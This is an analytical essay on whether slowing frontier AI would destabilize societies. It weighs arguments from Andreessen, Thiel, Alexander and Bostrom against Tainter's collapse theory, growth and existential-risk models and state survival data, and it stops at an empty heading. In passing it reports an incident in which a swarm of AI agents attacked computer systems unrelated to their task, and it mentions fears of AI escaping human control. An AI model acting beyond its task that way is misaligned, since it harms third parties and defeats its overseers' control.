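# Do Technological Slowdowns Destabilize Societies? The Historical Evidence and the Case of AI

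## The argument that slowing AI would bring instability

Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have debated whether to pause or slow the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and their successors. Supporters of a pause mostly cite the danger that AI will escape human control or help people build weapons. Opponents mostly cite the benefits that a pause would delay and the chance that China would overtake the United States. Some opponents also argue that a society whose technology stops advancing falls into internal conflict and may eventually collapse. If they are right, anyone weighing a pause against the dangers of AI must count this risk too. Their claim also applies to past societies, many of which lived through long periods of slow technical change, and historians and economists know a good deal about what became of them.

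### Who makes the argument

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the bluntest version of this argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He compared societies to sharks, which grow or die, and wrote that a lack of growth leads to "zero-sum thinking, internal fighting, degradation, collapse, and ultimately death". Zero-sum thinking is the belief that one person's or group's gain must be another's loss. Andreessen argued that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can sustain it indefinitely, because populations in rich countries are declining and resource use faces physical and political limits. He gave no historical examples of stagnation leading to collapse. In a separate passage on AI, he argued that slowing it would cause deaths that better medicine and safer machines could have prevented. Readers have to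 combine the two passages to get the claim that an AI pause would endanger the social order.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, had described a mechanism twelve years earlier in *The End of the Future*, a 2011 essay for National Review. He argued that Western democracies work by striking bargains that benefit most people most of the time, and that growth makes these bargains possible. Without growth, he wrote, there is "a loser for every winner", the losers suspect a racket, and politics turns nasty. Thiel was writing about a general technological slowdown that he dated to about 1970, and he thought the whole modern political order depended on ending it. But the harm he described was bitterness between winners and losers, which is far less severe than the collapse Andreessen wrote about.

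In a 2023 summary of a debate about pausing AI, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. If AI never arrives, he thought there was a chance of 50% or more that within a hundred years "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela", a country whose economy had collapsed. He thought the most likely cause of death was a weapon made with synthetic biology. Failing that, he expected the world to grow poorer and its institutions to weaken over a few generations. Stagnation was only one of the causes he listed, along with authoritarian and mob politics, falling birth rates and a supposed genetic decline in ability. The forecast also assumed that governments would ban genetic enhancement, the one other technology that Alexander thought could change the outcome.

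Alexander still favored considering a pause. He thought that short, carefully tailored pauses could greatly improve the odds that AI goes well without adding too much to the risk of social collapse.

One reader checked the six pieces that Alexander had linked in support of the Venezuela forecast and replied that they came nowhere near showing it. The piece on technology described slower progress, not collapse or regression. Another described cost disease, the tendency of services such as teaching and nursing to become more expensive as other industries become more productive. Cost disease has coexisted with two centuries of growth, and a second reader added that it is a by-product of growth. The first reader also pointed out that the Soviet Union and post-1980 China both grew under far more intolerance of dissent than Americans now face. In the piece on population, Alexander himself had expected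 the world's population to be still rising slightly in 2100. The reply does not prove the forecast wrong, and Alexander may have had reasons that he did not link. But it identifies a recurring gap in this debate, where people treat evidence that progress is slowing as evidence that it will reverse.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) set out the AI version of the argument most directly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He listed fourteen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. In one, a pause leads to recession, general pessimism and lowered hopes, and people then see the world as a zero-sum battle over limited resources and become more tribal and more prone to conflict. In others, work moves to less scrupulous countries, a control apparatus drifts toward totalitarianism, or a brief moratorium becomes a permanent ban. Bostrom called the possibilities "many and quite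 plausible" but gave no probability for any of them, and wrote that the analysis does not on its own imply any particular policy.

The recession item is also absent from the paper's calculations. Bostrom argues against a long delay mainly because people would keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) lowered their mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, doing so raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. In later versions of the model, safety work reduces *x* over time, and for many settings the best choice is to pause for months or a few years after the technology exists but before its full release. Bostrom, like Alexander, takes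 the zero-sum danger seriously but still allows for a short pause.

### What people propose in 2026

Current proposals are much narrower than an end to technological progress. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option of a slowdown rather than an immediate slowdown, arguing that competition stops any company or country from slowing alone and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together.

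Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a signatory, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability would greatly reduce the danger.

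Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, turned this into an outline for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a pace for the frontier as a whole. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the speed limit to be a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to improve its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, has delayed its next training run from November to January at the earliest, and is holding back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

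Opponents of slowing AI have so far relied on objections other than instability. In September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, questioned why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, told CBS News that "we should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", though without shipping anything unsafe (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). He suggested that alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks also serves as a sales pitch (Hsiao, 2026, *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*). Huang's appeal to American prosperity comes closest to the argument about instability, but a loss of prosperity does not amount to a breakdown of order.

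Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, want a more drastic measure, a treaty with no end date that would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. An argument about the long-run effects of stagnation applies far more strongly to such a ban than to a 90-day wait.

### The chain of causes

Put together from these sources, the argument has four steps:

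1. A pause in frontier AI slows technology as a whole.
2. Slower technology slows the growth of income per person.
3. Slower growth breeds conflict within the society.
4. Conflict breaks the state.

Each step of the argument can fail even if the others hold. Whether a pause in AI slows technology in general depends on how much invention already relies on the newest models, and on where engineers and investment would go instead. Slower invention may not slow growth much for some time, because farms, hospitals and firms take decades to adopt existing techniques, and a poor country can grow quickly by copying a rich one. A society with slow growth may stay peaceful if its courts, elections and welfare payments still settle disputes. And most riots, strikes and even attempted coups do not bring down the state.

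Confidence in the argument should depend on how many steps it has. If each of the four steps has a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The 70% figure is only an illustration, but an argument can be unlikely to hold as a whole even when each step is plausible.

However, a slowdown could cause instability in ways other than this chain. In Bostrom's version, pessimism accompanies recession, and lowered hopes might make people think in zero-sum terms even if incomes kept rising. Alexander's forecast includes falling birth rates and a turn against liberal politics, either of which could weaken a country without any fighting. If one step in the chain failed, the argument would be weaker but not refuted, although a proponent who relies on another route needs separate evidence for it.

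The proponents also disagree about what a slowdown would ultimately cause, which affects what counts as evidence. Instability covers riots, political violence, civil war and irregular changes of government such as coups, though studies define it differently. State breakdown is the loss of a central government's ability to rule, usually through revolt, civil war or bankruptcy. Collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of political organization, population or economic complexity across a whole society. France suffered a state breakdown in 1789, but French society did not collapse, and a new state was soon conscripting hundreds of thousands of soldiers. A finding that protests increase in bad years would support Thiel's account of politics but give very little support to Andreessen's claim that societies, like sharks, grow or die.

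### Slower, smaller, narrower, shorter

A technological slowdown is a fall in the rate at which people invent and adopt new techniques, while the techniques already in use remain. Stagnation is a long period of little or no growth in technology or in income per person. Contraction is a fall in total output or income. People often confuse the three, but their effects differ greatly. An economy whose income per person grows by 2% a year is 81% richer after thirty years, while one growing at 1% is 35% richer. People in the slower economy end up with much less than they could have had, but nobody has had to become poorer. If income instead shrinks by 2% a year, a sixth of it is gone within nine years, and governments have to decide who will bear the loss. Thiel's "loser for every winner" describes an economy with no growth, not one that has merely slowed.

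Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and to accelerate growth greatly. If he is right, a delay gives up a very large gain, but it leaves growth near its earlier rate, on which existing pensions, debts and political bargains are based. The exception would be an economy that has already borrowed and invested in expectation of those gains, where disappointment could cause a recession. How far this is true of the present economy depends on AI's share of current growth.

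A deliberate slowdown is one that governments or companies choose and limit to a specific technology. Under Amodei's waiting period, hospitals and programmers would keep the AI they have, and work on batteries and vaccines would continue. Andreessen, however, warns about a society that has stopped growing altogether. Slowing frontier AI would have that effect only if it becomes the main source of invention in every other field. This is a serious possibility, and it makes the instability argument stronger against a pause in the 2030s than against one in 2023. But it is a prediction, and the history of earlier technologies offers only a loose analogy for it.

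The effects also depend on who slows. A country that slows alone can still import or copy what others invent, which limits the harm to its living standards. Its main danger is that rivals may gain on it in arms and trade. If every country slows together, no rival pulls ahead, but no country is left to continue the work. Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of pause along these lines. If a leading company spends its head start on safety, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A tightly enforced international prohibition has no such limit and carries a greater risk of becoming permanent. At present the first kind could not last long. Amodei has noted, in Parekh's summary, that the leading American laboratories are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese rivals seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

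Length matters most of all, and Alexander's forecast shows how much. A hazard rate is the chance that a state still standing ends in the next year, or in some other short period, and the same arithmetic works for Alexander's broader disaster. If a 50% risk were spread evenly over a century, the yearly hazard *h* would satisfy (1 − *h*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.5, so *h* would be about 0.7%. Delaying AI by a given time exposes the world to that hazard for that much longer:

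| Delay | Added risk at an even hazard |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.2% |
| 2 years | 1.4% |
| 30 years | 19% |
| 100 years | 50% |

Even so, the table overstates what stagnation contributes. Alexander expected the social trends to take generations to reach a crisis, so less of the risk falls in the early years, and he thought synthetic biology was the threat most likely to kill people. He also doubted that a pause could last a century, since computing keeps getting cheaper. He used a forecasting tool that put the arrival of transformative AI at 2040, and even with drastic limits on computing power he could not push the date beyond 2070. The instability argument is harder to dismiss for a thirty-year delay like that one than for a short pause. Anyone who makes social collapse the main objection to a pause of months or a couple of years must also argue that the pause will not end on schedule.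 Bostrom's item about a moratorium that becomes a permanent ban is such an argument, but it concerns how regulators behave more than the effects of stagnation.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of the argument has to include societies whose technology stalled and that survived, as well as those that collapsed. Looking only at collapses can make stagnation seem destabilizing when it isn't. Imagine 100 societies, of which 95 have slow-moving technology and 5 have fast. Over some period, 19 of the slow ones and 1 of the fast ones collapse. A historian who studies only the 20 collapses will find that 95% of them followed technological stagnation, and may conclude that stagnation causes collapse. But one in five societies collapsed in both groups, so slowness made no difference.

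The example is close to the real situation. Before about 1800, technology advanced very slowly in most societies. Important inventions appeared, such as the heavy plow, the windmill and printing, but in most centuries farmers worked much as their grandparents had, and average incomes rose little if at all over the long run. Almost every collapse or golden age before the industrial age therefore followed a period of slow technical change. Because slow change was nearly constant, it cannot by itself explain why a state fell in one century after surviving the previous three. It could still have mattered indirectly, by leaving states with smaller reserves when drought, plague or invasion came. It would then have raised the hazard rate in every period, and some other cause would have determined when the collapse came.

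A second difficulty is establishing whether stagnation came before instability. Civil war closes workshops, scatters skilled people and cuts trade routes, so technique and income usually decline when a state breaks down, whatever caused the breakdown. Stagnation can count as a cause only if it came first, by a margin that the surviving evidence can detect. This is hard to show for ancient societies, where archaeologists may be able to date a change only to within decades. Stagnation and instability can also share a cause. A long drought, for example, may shrink harvests and provoke revolt without one having caused the other.

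Finally, fast technological change has risks too. New machines destroy trades, move people into cities and shift power between classes and between countries. Amodei counts serious economic disruption among the dangers of AI. Bostrom allows that systems just short of general human ability could spread bioweapons, destabilize politics or set off a major war, and tests what happens if the yearly death rate doubles when such systems arrive. In that model the extra danger is a reason to wait less, because more advanced AI would protect people from it. Someone who doubted that protection could take the same danger as a reason to slow down earlier. To count against a pause, the historical evidence would have to show that stagnant societies break down more often than societies in the middle of a technological upheaval.

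The one good reply to the evidence from before 1800 is that modern democracies may be fragile in a way that older states were not, because they have built pension systems, public debts and party platforms on the assumption that incomes will rise. Peasants who had never known growth did not expect it, and their rulers had not promised it. This is Thiel's position and probably the most defensible version of the argument. But if only societies accustomed to growth are at risk, the fall of Rome and the abandonment of the Maya cities no longer support the argument, and its evidence has to come from the two centuries or so in which sustained growth has been normal anywhere.

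## Theories in which stagnation leads to collapse

Two theories offer reasons why a society that stopped growing would die, which Andreessen's comparison with sharks does not. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, argued that societies solve their problems in ways that take ever more resources, until they have too few left to solve the next one. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argued that a society that stops advancing at a dangerous level of technology remains in danger for longer. Their model concerns humanity's survival rather than the collapse of states, which Tainter wanted to explain, and it does not include riots, coups or revolutions.

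### Tainter's curve

Tainter used "complexity" to mean the size of a society, the number of its distinct parts and specialized roles, and the institutions that hold them together. He defined collapse as the loss of much of that complexity within a few decades, after a society has maintained it for more than a generation or two. The breakup of Charlemagne's empire does not count, because the empire had not maintained its complexity for that long.

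Tainter's theory has four premises. Societies are organizations for solving problems, they need energy to keep running, and more complex societies need more resources per person. The fourth and most important premise is that investment in complexity often reaches a point where each addition brings a smaller return than the last. Tainter argued that this happens because people first try general solutions that need few resources, so only more demanding ones remain when the next drought or invasion comes. Societies also seldom give up the old solutions. Armies rarely shrink, taxes rise more often than they fall, and monuments need upkeep. Much of the new investment therefore only restores what people had before. If harvests fail and a new irrigation bureaucracy brings farmers back to 2,000 calories per person per day, they eat as much as they used to but now also support the bureaucrats.

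Tainter drew the benefits of complexity as a curve that climbs steeply, flattens, peaks and then falls. The figures below are invented to illustrate that curve, and they assume that each layer of administration uses 10 units of resources.

| Layers | Total cost | Total benefit | Benefit added by the last layer | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
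| 3 | 30 | 62 | 12 | 32 |
| 4 | 40 | 66 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 50 | 62 | −4 | 12 |
| 6 | 60 | 50 | −12 | −10 |

Returns diminish after the second layer, but the third is still worth having because it adds 12 units and takes 10. Diminishing returns are not harmful in themselves, and every healthy economy has them. The harm starts with the fourth layer, which takes more than it adds. A society with three layers could absorb the loss of 20 units in a bad harvest, but one with five could not. With six layers, people receive the same 50 units of benefit as with two, and give up three times as much for them.

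Tainter thought that a society far along the curve of diminishing returns becomes vulnerable because it has no reserves left to meet a large shock. Its provinces and villages also get little for their taxes, so they have reason to break away or to stop defending the state. He regarded collapse as a way to economize, and often a sensible one for the people who chose it. North Africa grew more prosperous under the Vandals than it had been under Rome, and declined again when the eastern emperor Justinian reconquered it and brought back imperial taxes. But Tainter expected a modern collapse to cause an overwhelming loss of life, because most people in industrial countries cannot grow their own food.

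Tainter argued that a society doesn't stop at three layers because it keeps facing new problems. Hunter-gatherers can scatter when food runs short, but farmers in a densely settled country have nowhere to go, so they have to organize.

### Roman silver and Roman soldiers

Rome was Tainter's main case. Its early conquests paid for themselves. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of Macedonia and could stop taxing themselves, and the annexation of Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state budget. But Rome could plunder each province only once and then had to garrison it every year. When Augustus largely ended the expansion, the government had to live on taxes from the harvest, which covered ordinary expenses but left little for a war or a plague.

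Emperors made up the difference by putting less silver into the denarius, the coin in which they paid the army. Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, dated the first step to AD 64, when Nero cut the silver content from 98% to 93%. The 1988 book gives figures for later reigns, and for the army's pay and size:

| Emperor | Silver in the denarius | A soldier's yearly pay | Legions |
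|---|---|---|---|
| Augustus (27 BC–AD 14) | about 98% | 225 denarii | 25 |
| Domitian (81–96) | 91% | 300 denarii | 30 |
| Septimius Severus (193–211) | 58% | 400 denarii | 33 |

By the 260s the main silver coin contained less than 5% silver. A measure of wheat cost half a denarius in the second century, 100 on the emperor Diocletian's official price list of 301, and more than 10,000 in Egypt by 338. Diocletian and Constantine saved the empire by enlarging the state. The army grew from about 300,000 men before 235 to between 500,000 and 600,000, the civil service roughly doubled, and the law tied farmers to the land and sons to their fathers' trades. Landowners owed tax on a field whether or not anyone worked it. By the 370s farmers in some provinces had abandoned a third to a half of the arable land. The spending won no new territory, and by the fifth century some taxpayers hoped the barbarians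 would free them from paying for it.

The Roman case fits the theory, but the figures for pay and coinage are weaker evidence than they seem. Measured by silver content, a soldier's pay under Severus was equivalent to 233 pure denarii, against about 220 under Augustus. Emperors also made the coin lighter, so the true difference was even smaller. Most of the rise in pay therefore only offset the debasement, and until about 211 the extra cost of the army came mainly from having more soldiers. There is also no comparable series for what Romans got in return, such as safety from raids or usable roads, so the evidence for the falling half of the curve is Tainter's reading of the written sources. He wrote that a quantitative test was impossible for ancient societies, and aimed only to show that the theory helps make sense of real cases.

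He also gave technology a smaller role in Rome's fall than people who cite Rome against a slowdown might expect. Since technical innovation has been rare in history, he thought that asking why Rome failed to develop economically amounted to asking why it was not abnormal. In his account, the change between Rome's rise and its fall was in the cost of running the empire.

### Attempts to measure the thesis

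Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, tried to derive Tainter's curve from physical assumptions. Their model has four stocks: natural resources, the economy, bureaucracy (which includes the army, court and priesthood) and pollution. Resources flow into the economy, the economy feeds the bureaucracy, and all of them end as pollution. Production is proportional to the remaining resources times the size of the economy, and bureaucracy raises it somewhat, multiplying it by one plus the size of the bureaucracy. When they plotted production against bureaucracy, the line rose and then fell, much as Tainter had drawn it, but it then turned back on itself. Cutting the bureaucracy late in the cycle did not restore the earlier prosperity, because the resources were gone.

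Bardi and colleagues found similar curves when they plotted Roman state income against the size of the army, and in data on nineteenth-century American whaling and Japanese fisheries. This supports Tainter less than it appears to, because a simpler version of the model, with only resources and an economy, also produces a curve like his. Depletion can therefore create the shape without any bureaucracy. Whaling is an example, since the whalers' main problem was overhunting. Bardi and colleagues also noted that Tainter's 1988 book never mentions the exhaustion of Rome's gold and silver mines in Spain, which could have forced emperors to debase the coinage however efficient their administration was. The model does not include invention, so it cannot show what slower invention would do.

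Roman and Palmer's *Growth and Decline* (2019) also modeled the empire through army size and debasement. They concluded that preventing decline required a high degree of central control, which they saw as consistent with structural-demographic theory. Most readers of Tainter draw nearly the opposite lesson from him.

There is more data on Tainter's claim that research itself has diminishing returns than on the rest of his thesis. He cited records from seventeen laboratories in the 1950s, where doubling the amount of research required a 450% increase in investment. He also cited an estimate that research spending had to grow by 4–5% a year to raise productivity by 2%, a trend that would eventually require everyone to become a scientist if it continued indefinitely.

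Economists have since measured this more carefully. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started from a simple identity:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

If growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. A well-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate, according to an estimate reported in The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). That is about 5.5% a year, not far above the estimate Tainter quoted three decades earlier. So far the United States has roughly kept up. The number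 of Americans in research and development has grown more than twentyfold since 1930, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research.

The decline may have causes other than a shortage of good ideas. The Register reported that the economists acknowledged that companies may be doing more research to protect themselves from competitors, and that a fall in publicly funded research as a share of the economy may have hurt productivity. A government could correct both problems.

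Patent studies disagree about whether innovation is becoming less productive. Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter (2010), in *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation*, used American patent records and found that patents per inventor had fallen. That ratio falls whenever research teams grow, since more people share each patent. Larger teams may be the kind of rising cost Tainter had in mind, but they may also produce better inventions. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study of US firms over 45 years, which found that patents per unit of research input had risen. The average firm's growth, after allowing for its patents, had fallen. One study measures patents against inventors and the other against research input, and both depend on what firms choose to patent, so neither settles whether ideas are becoming scarcer.

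Tainter's modern example is less convincing. In the 2006 article he reported that the productivity of American health care fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. His index divides life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health. A country that triples that share cannot also triple life expectancy, so the index will fall in almost any country that spends much more on medicine, even if the extra money is well spent.

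### What Tainter's theory implies for a slowdown

In Tainter's scheme, a new technique or energy source raises the whole curve. If an invention added 20 units of benefit at every level in the table above, a society with five layers would have 32 units left over instead of 12, and could survive the bad harvest. Returns would then diminish again from the higher level. Invention delays the decline but does not prevent it, and a technological slowdown would bring it sooner. This is the best support the theory gives opponents of a pause.

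This process is slow, however. Tainter wrote that a people with enough reserves can endure declining returns for centuries, though he warned that modern societies change faster than ancient ones. By his account, the Western Roman Empire was already past its best returns under Augustus, yet it lasted more than four hundred years after him. Delaying one technology by a year or two would make little difference on that timescale.

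The theory also gives a reason for caution about expensive research. Tainter expected that industrial countries would have to move money into science and engineering from the rest of the economy, which would lower living standards for a time. By the same logic, a research program that costs more than it returns only adds to the burden of complexity. Tainter hoped for a new and more abundant source of energy, and wanted every industrial country to fund the search for one. A pause in frontier AI would conflict with that advice to the extent that the search depends on frontier AI.

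Tainter did write about slowing down on purpose, in response to environmentalists who wanted smaller economies. He called unilateral economic deceleration "equivalent to, and as foolhardy as, unilateral disarmament". His reason was military, since a state that falls behind invites a rival to dominate it. He thought it unrealistic to expect the diplomatic guarantees that rivals would need before slowing down together. He came closer to Thiel's argument a page later, where he predicted that stagnant or falling living standards would cause political conflicts, which the spread of nuclear weapons would make more dangerous. He offered no evidence there for this prediction.

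### Societies that simplified and survived

Complexity, the central quantity in Tainter's theory, has no unit. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* observes that he uses the term loosely, for farming, fuel extraction, science, education and government. Without a common measure, nobody can tell where a society is on his curve of returns to complexity until it has collapsed, and it is then tempting to assume that its returns had been falling.

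Many societies under similar strain did not collapse. In the 2006 article, Tainter himself described how the Byzantine Empire, the eastern half of the Roman state, recovered in the seventh and eighth centuries. It had lost Syria, Palestine and Egypt to Arab armies and could not pay its soldiers, even after halving their pay in 616 and again around 659. The government gave them land in return for hereditary service and ran the provinces through the army. Soldiers now grew food instead of living on taxes, and they fought better because they were defending their own farms. After 840 the empire nearly doubled in size. Western European states, by contrast, fought one another for centuries at ever greater expense, and sustained this with new technology, the produce of colonies and later fossil fuels. Tainter attributed much of this to luck, since the new resources happened to be available.

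The Byzantine case raises a problem with Tainter's definition of collapse. Cities shrank to fortified hilltops, schooling declined to basic reading and arithmetic, and the central government became much simpler. This looks rather like a collapse by the standard of his 1988 book, but Tainter called it resilience because the state survived and recovered. If the same loss of complexity can count as either collapse or resilience, the theory explains why a society simplifies but not whether the state will survive it.

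In the book, Tainter had also explained the eastern empire's survival by arguing that collapse can happen only in a power vacuum. Where a strong neighbor exists, it takes over the failing state, and the society stays complex under a new ruler. He concluded that no single modern country can collapse by itself, because others would absorb it or bail it out, and that the next collapse would have to be global. This makes the theory very hard to refute, because a society with falling returns may collapse, be absorbed by a neighbor, simplify, or find a new source of energy, and all of these outcomes are consistent with it. The theory supports a fairly confident prediction only of fiscal trouble, which is much less severe than collapse.

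### Staying exposed for longer

In his book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill combined falling research productivity with a different danger. A video by A Happier World summarizes the chapter on stagnation. It gives an estimate, which it calls conservative, that each doubling of the level of technology takes four times as much research as the last. If the number of researchers stayed fixed and one doubling took 10 years, the next would take 40 and the one after that 160. Progress would become very slow but never quite stop. Neither the population nor the share of people who do research can grow forever, so a slowdown of this kind is likely unless AI can take over the research.

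According to the video, a society stuck at the technology of the 1920s would have run out of fossil fuels and collapsed. One stuck at today's level would remain exposed to nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, and the chance that one of them would destroy it would grow over time. The video also cites two historical slowdowns, in ancient Greece and in the Islamic world after the eleventh century, but neither supports the idea that stagnation causes societies to collapse. In Greece, growth leveled off after Macedon and then Rome had conquered the cities.

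In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner described the same idea as a "time of perils", when humanity is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to care sufficiently about safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner turned this idea into a mathematical model of existential catastrophe, by which they mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. This definition excludes the fall of Rome or a civil war in a modern democracy.

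The model begins with the hazard rate δ, the chance of catastrophe per year. If the rate changes over time, the probability of surviving to year *t* is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(*s*) d*s*)

The integral adds up the hazard over the years to give the cumulative risk. With a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the formula reduces to *S*(*t*) = exp(−0.001 × *t*). The chance of survival is then 99.0% after ten years, 90.5% after a hundred and about 37% after a thousand. Over an unlimited time it falls to zero, and in this sense Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that permanent stagnation makes catastrophe inevitable. But the expected wait for a catastrophe at 0.1% is a thousand years, and a society that stagnated at a safer level of technology could last far longer.

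If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, faster progress lowers the risk accumulated at each level because society spends less time there. A dangerous stage with a yearly hazard of 0.1% adds 0.02 to the cumulative risk if it lasts 20 years, but 0.01 if it lasts 10. Speed therefore helps if later technology eventually makes the world safe fast enough to keep the cumulative risk finite. Otherwise, catastrophe comes sooner or later at any steady pace. The economists illustrate this by imagining that a shock returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

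Why should later technology be safer? In a second version of the model, a planner divides what society could produce between consumption and safety. The hazard is

δ = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β

where *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of potential output that people consume, and *k*, α and β are positive constants, with β greater than α. A poor society consumes everything (*x* = 1), so its hazard rises as technology advances. As people grow richer, another unit of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more for safety, and at some point the hazard starts to fall. Plotted over time it forms an inverted U, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with a curve that economists use for pollution.

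The result depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. If each doubling of consumption adds less to well-being than the one before, the hazard falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. Otherwise it does not, and the chance is zero.

In their worked example, technology grows by 2% a year, and they chose the constants so that the hazard is 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years. Humanity then has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Two years of complete technological standstill at today's hazard would add 0.002 to the cumulative risk and lower the chance of survival by about 0.13 points. Even a slight improvement in AI safety could outweigh that loss. For someone who puts the chance that AI destroys the world at 20%, as Scott Alexander did, a two-year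 pause would be worthwhile if it lowered that chance to 19.8%.

In the same example, stagnation becomes more dangerous than growth only after about two and a half centuries. On the growth path, the hazard first rises by 2% a year, then peaks and falls slowly, in the long run by about 0.4% a year. With the published constants, the risk over the next century is roughly 13% on the growth path and 10% under stagnation. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations could therefore accept the whole model and still prefer stagnation.

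### When faster progress raises the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set out several conditions under which their conclusion fails. Their basic result applies only when everything that affects the hazard accelerates, including safety measures. In their counterexample, the hazard equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + *t*)², regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Advocates of deliberately slowing frontier AI believe that it is similarly advancing faster than the means of controlling it. If they are right, slowing AI while safety research continues would reduce the danger, and the general argument against stagnation would not apply.

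The danger may also come from developing new technologies rather than having them. Nick Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn in which some balls are deadly. To model this kind of danger, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, each step carries the same risk at any speed, so slowing down only delays the risk. If ζ is 2, halving the speed cuts the yearly hazard to a quarter and doubles the time each step takes, so the total risk falls by half. If ζ is 0.5, halving the speed raises the total risk by about 41%. People who want to pace AI so that testers can keep up are in effect claiming that ζ is greater than 1. For any positive ζ, stopping completely and permanently is safest, because the remaining steps, some of them possibly deadly, never happen.

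A good policy response can make faster progress safer even when ζ is somewhat above 1, but this depends on the kind of safety measure. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against many risky experiments at once, so it costs no more when the experiments happen together. Protective equipment doesn't offer this saving, because every laboratory has to buy it.

Finally, the inverted U assumes a planner who spends the right amount on safety, and real governments may spend far too little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a sufficiently severe and lasting policy failure would make slower progress safer. They still conclude that people who care only about survival should often welcome technological advances, and should support restrictions only when these are well targeted and do little to slow general progress. They also deny that their model is an argument against regulating dangerous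 technologies, since one of the main ways growth reduces risk in the model is by bringing strict regulation sooner. They say that Andreessen's manifesto might be read as opposing any large sacrifice of consumption for safety, and that their paper does not support that view.

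## How long states last: survival statistics

Tainter thought that nobody could test his thesis numerically on ancient societies. But dates are easier to find than measurements of complexity. Historians know roughly when hundreds of states began and ended, and several researchers have used those dates to estimate whether states become more fragile as they age. Nearly all of these states existed when technology changed very slowly, so their lifespans also give some idea of how dangerous such conditions were for governments.

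### From dates to hazard rates

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods that doctors use to study how long patients live and engineers use to study how long machines run. To apply it to states, a researcher calculates each state's lifespan from its start and end dates. The survival curve, *S*(*t*), is the share of states that reach age *t*. The hazard rate at a given age is the share of states reaching that age that end within the next year. If 200 of 500 states reach age 150, and one of those 200 ends within a year, then *S*(150) is 40% and the hazard rate at that age is 0.5%.

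With a constant hazard of 0.5% a year, states last 200 years on average, and a 500-year-old state is as likely to survive the next 500 years as one founded yesterday. If the hazard rises with age, states wear out, as people and car engines do. If it falls with age, the longer a state has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. *Theories and Models*, a survey of ideas about predicting collapse, attributes a similar view to the writer Nassim Taleb, that each year a human project survives adds to its expected remaining life.

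The hazard can also fall and then rise again. *Cliophysics*, a study of political stability in Africa, found this U shape in some modern countries. The risk was high for new political systems, fell for a period, and rose again as governments lost legitimacy.

### Do states wear out?

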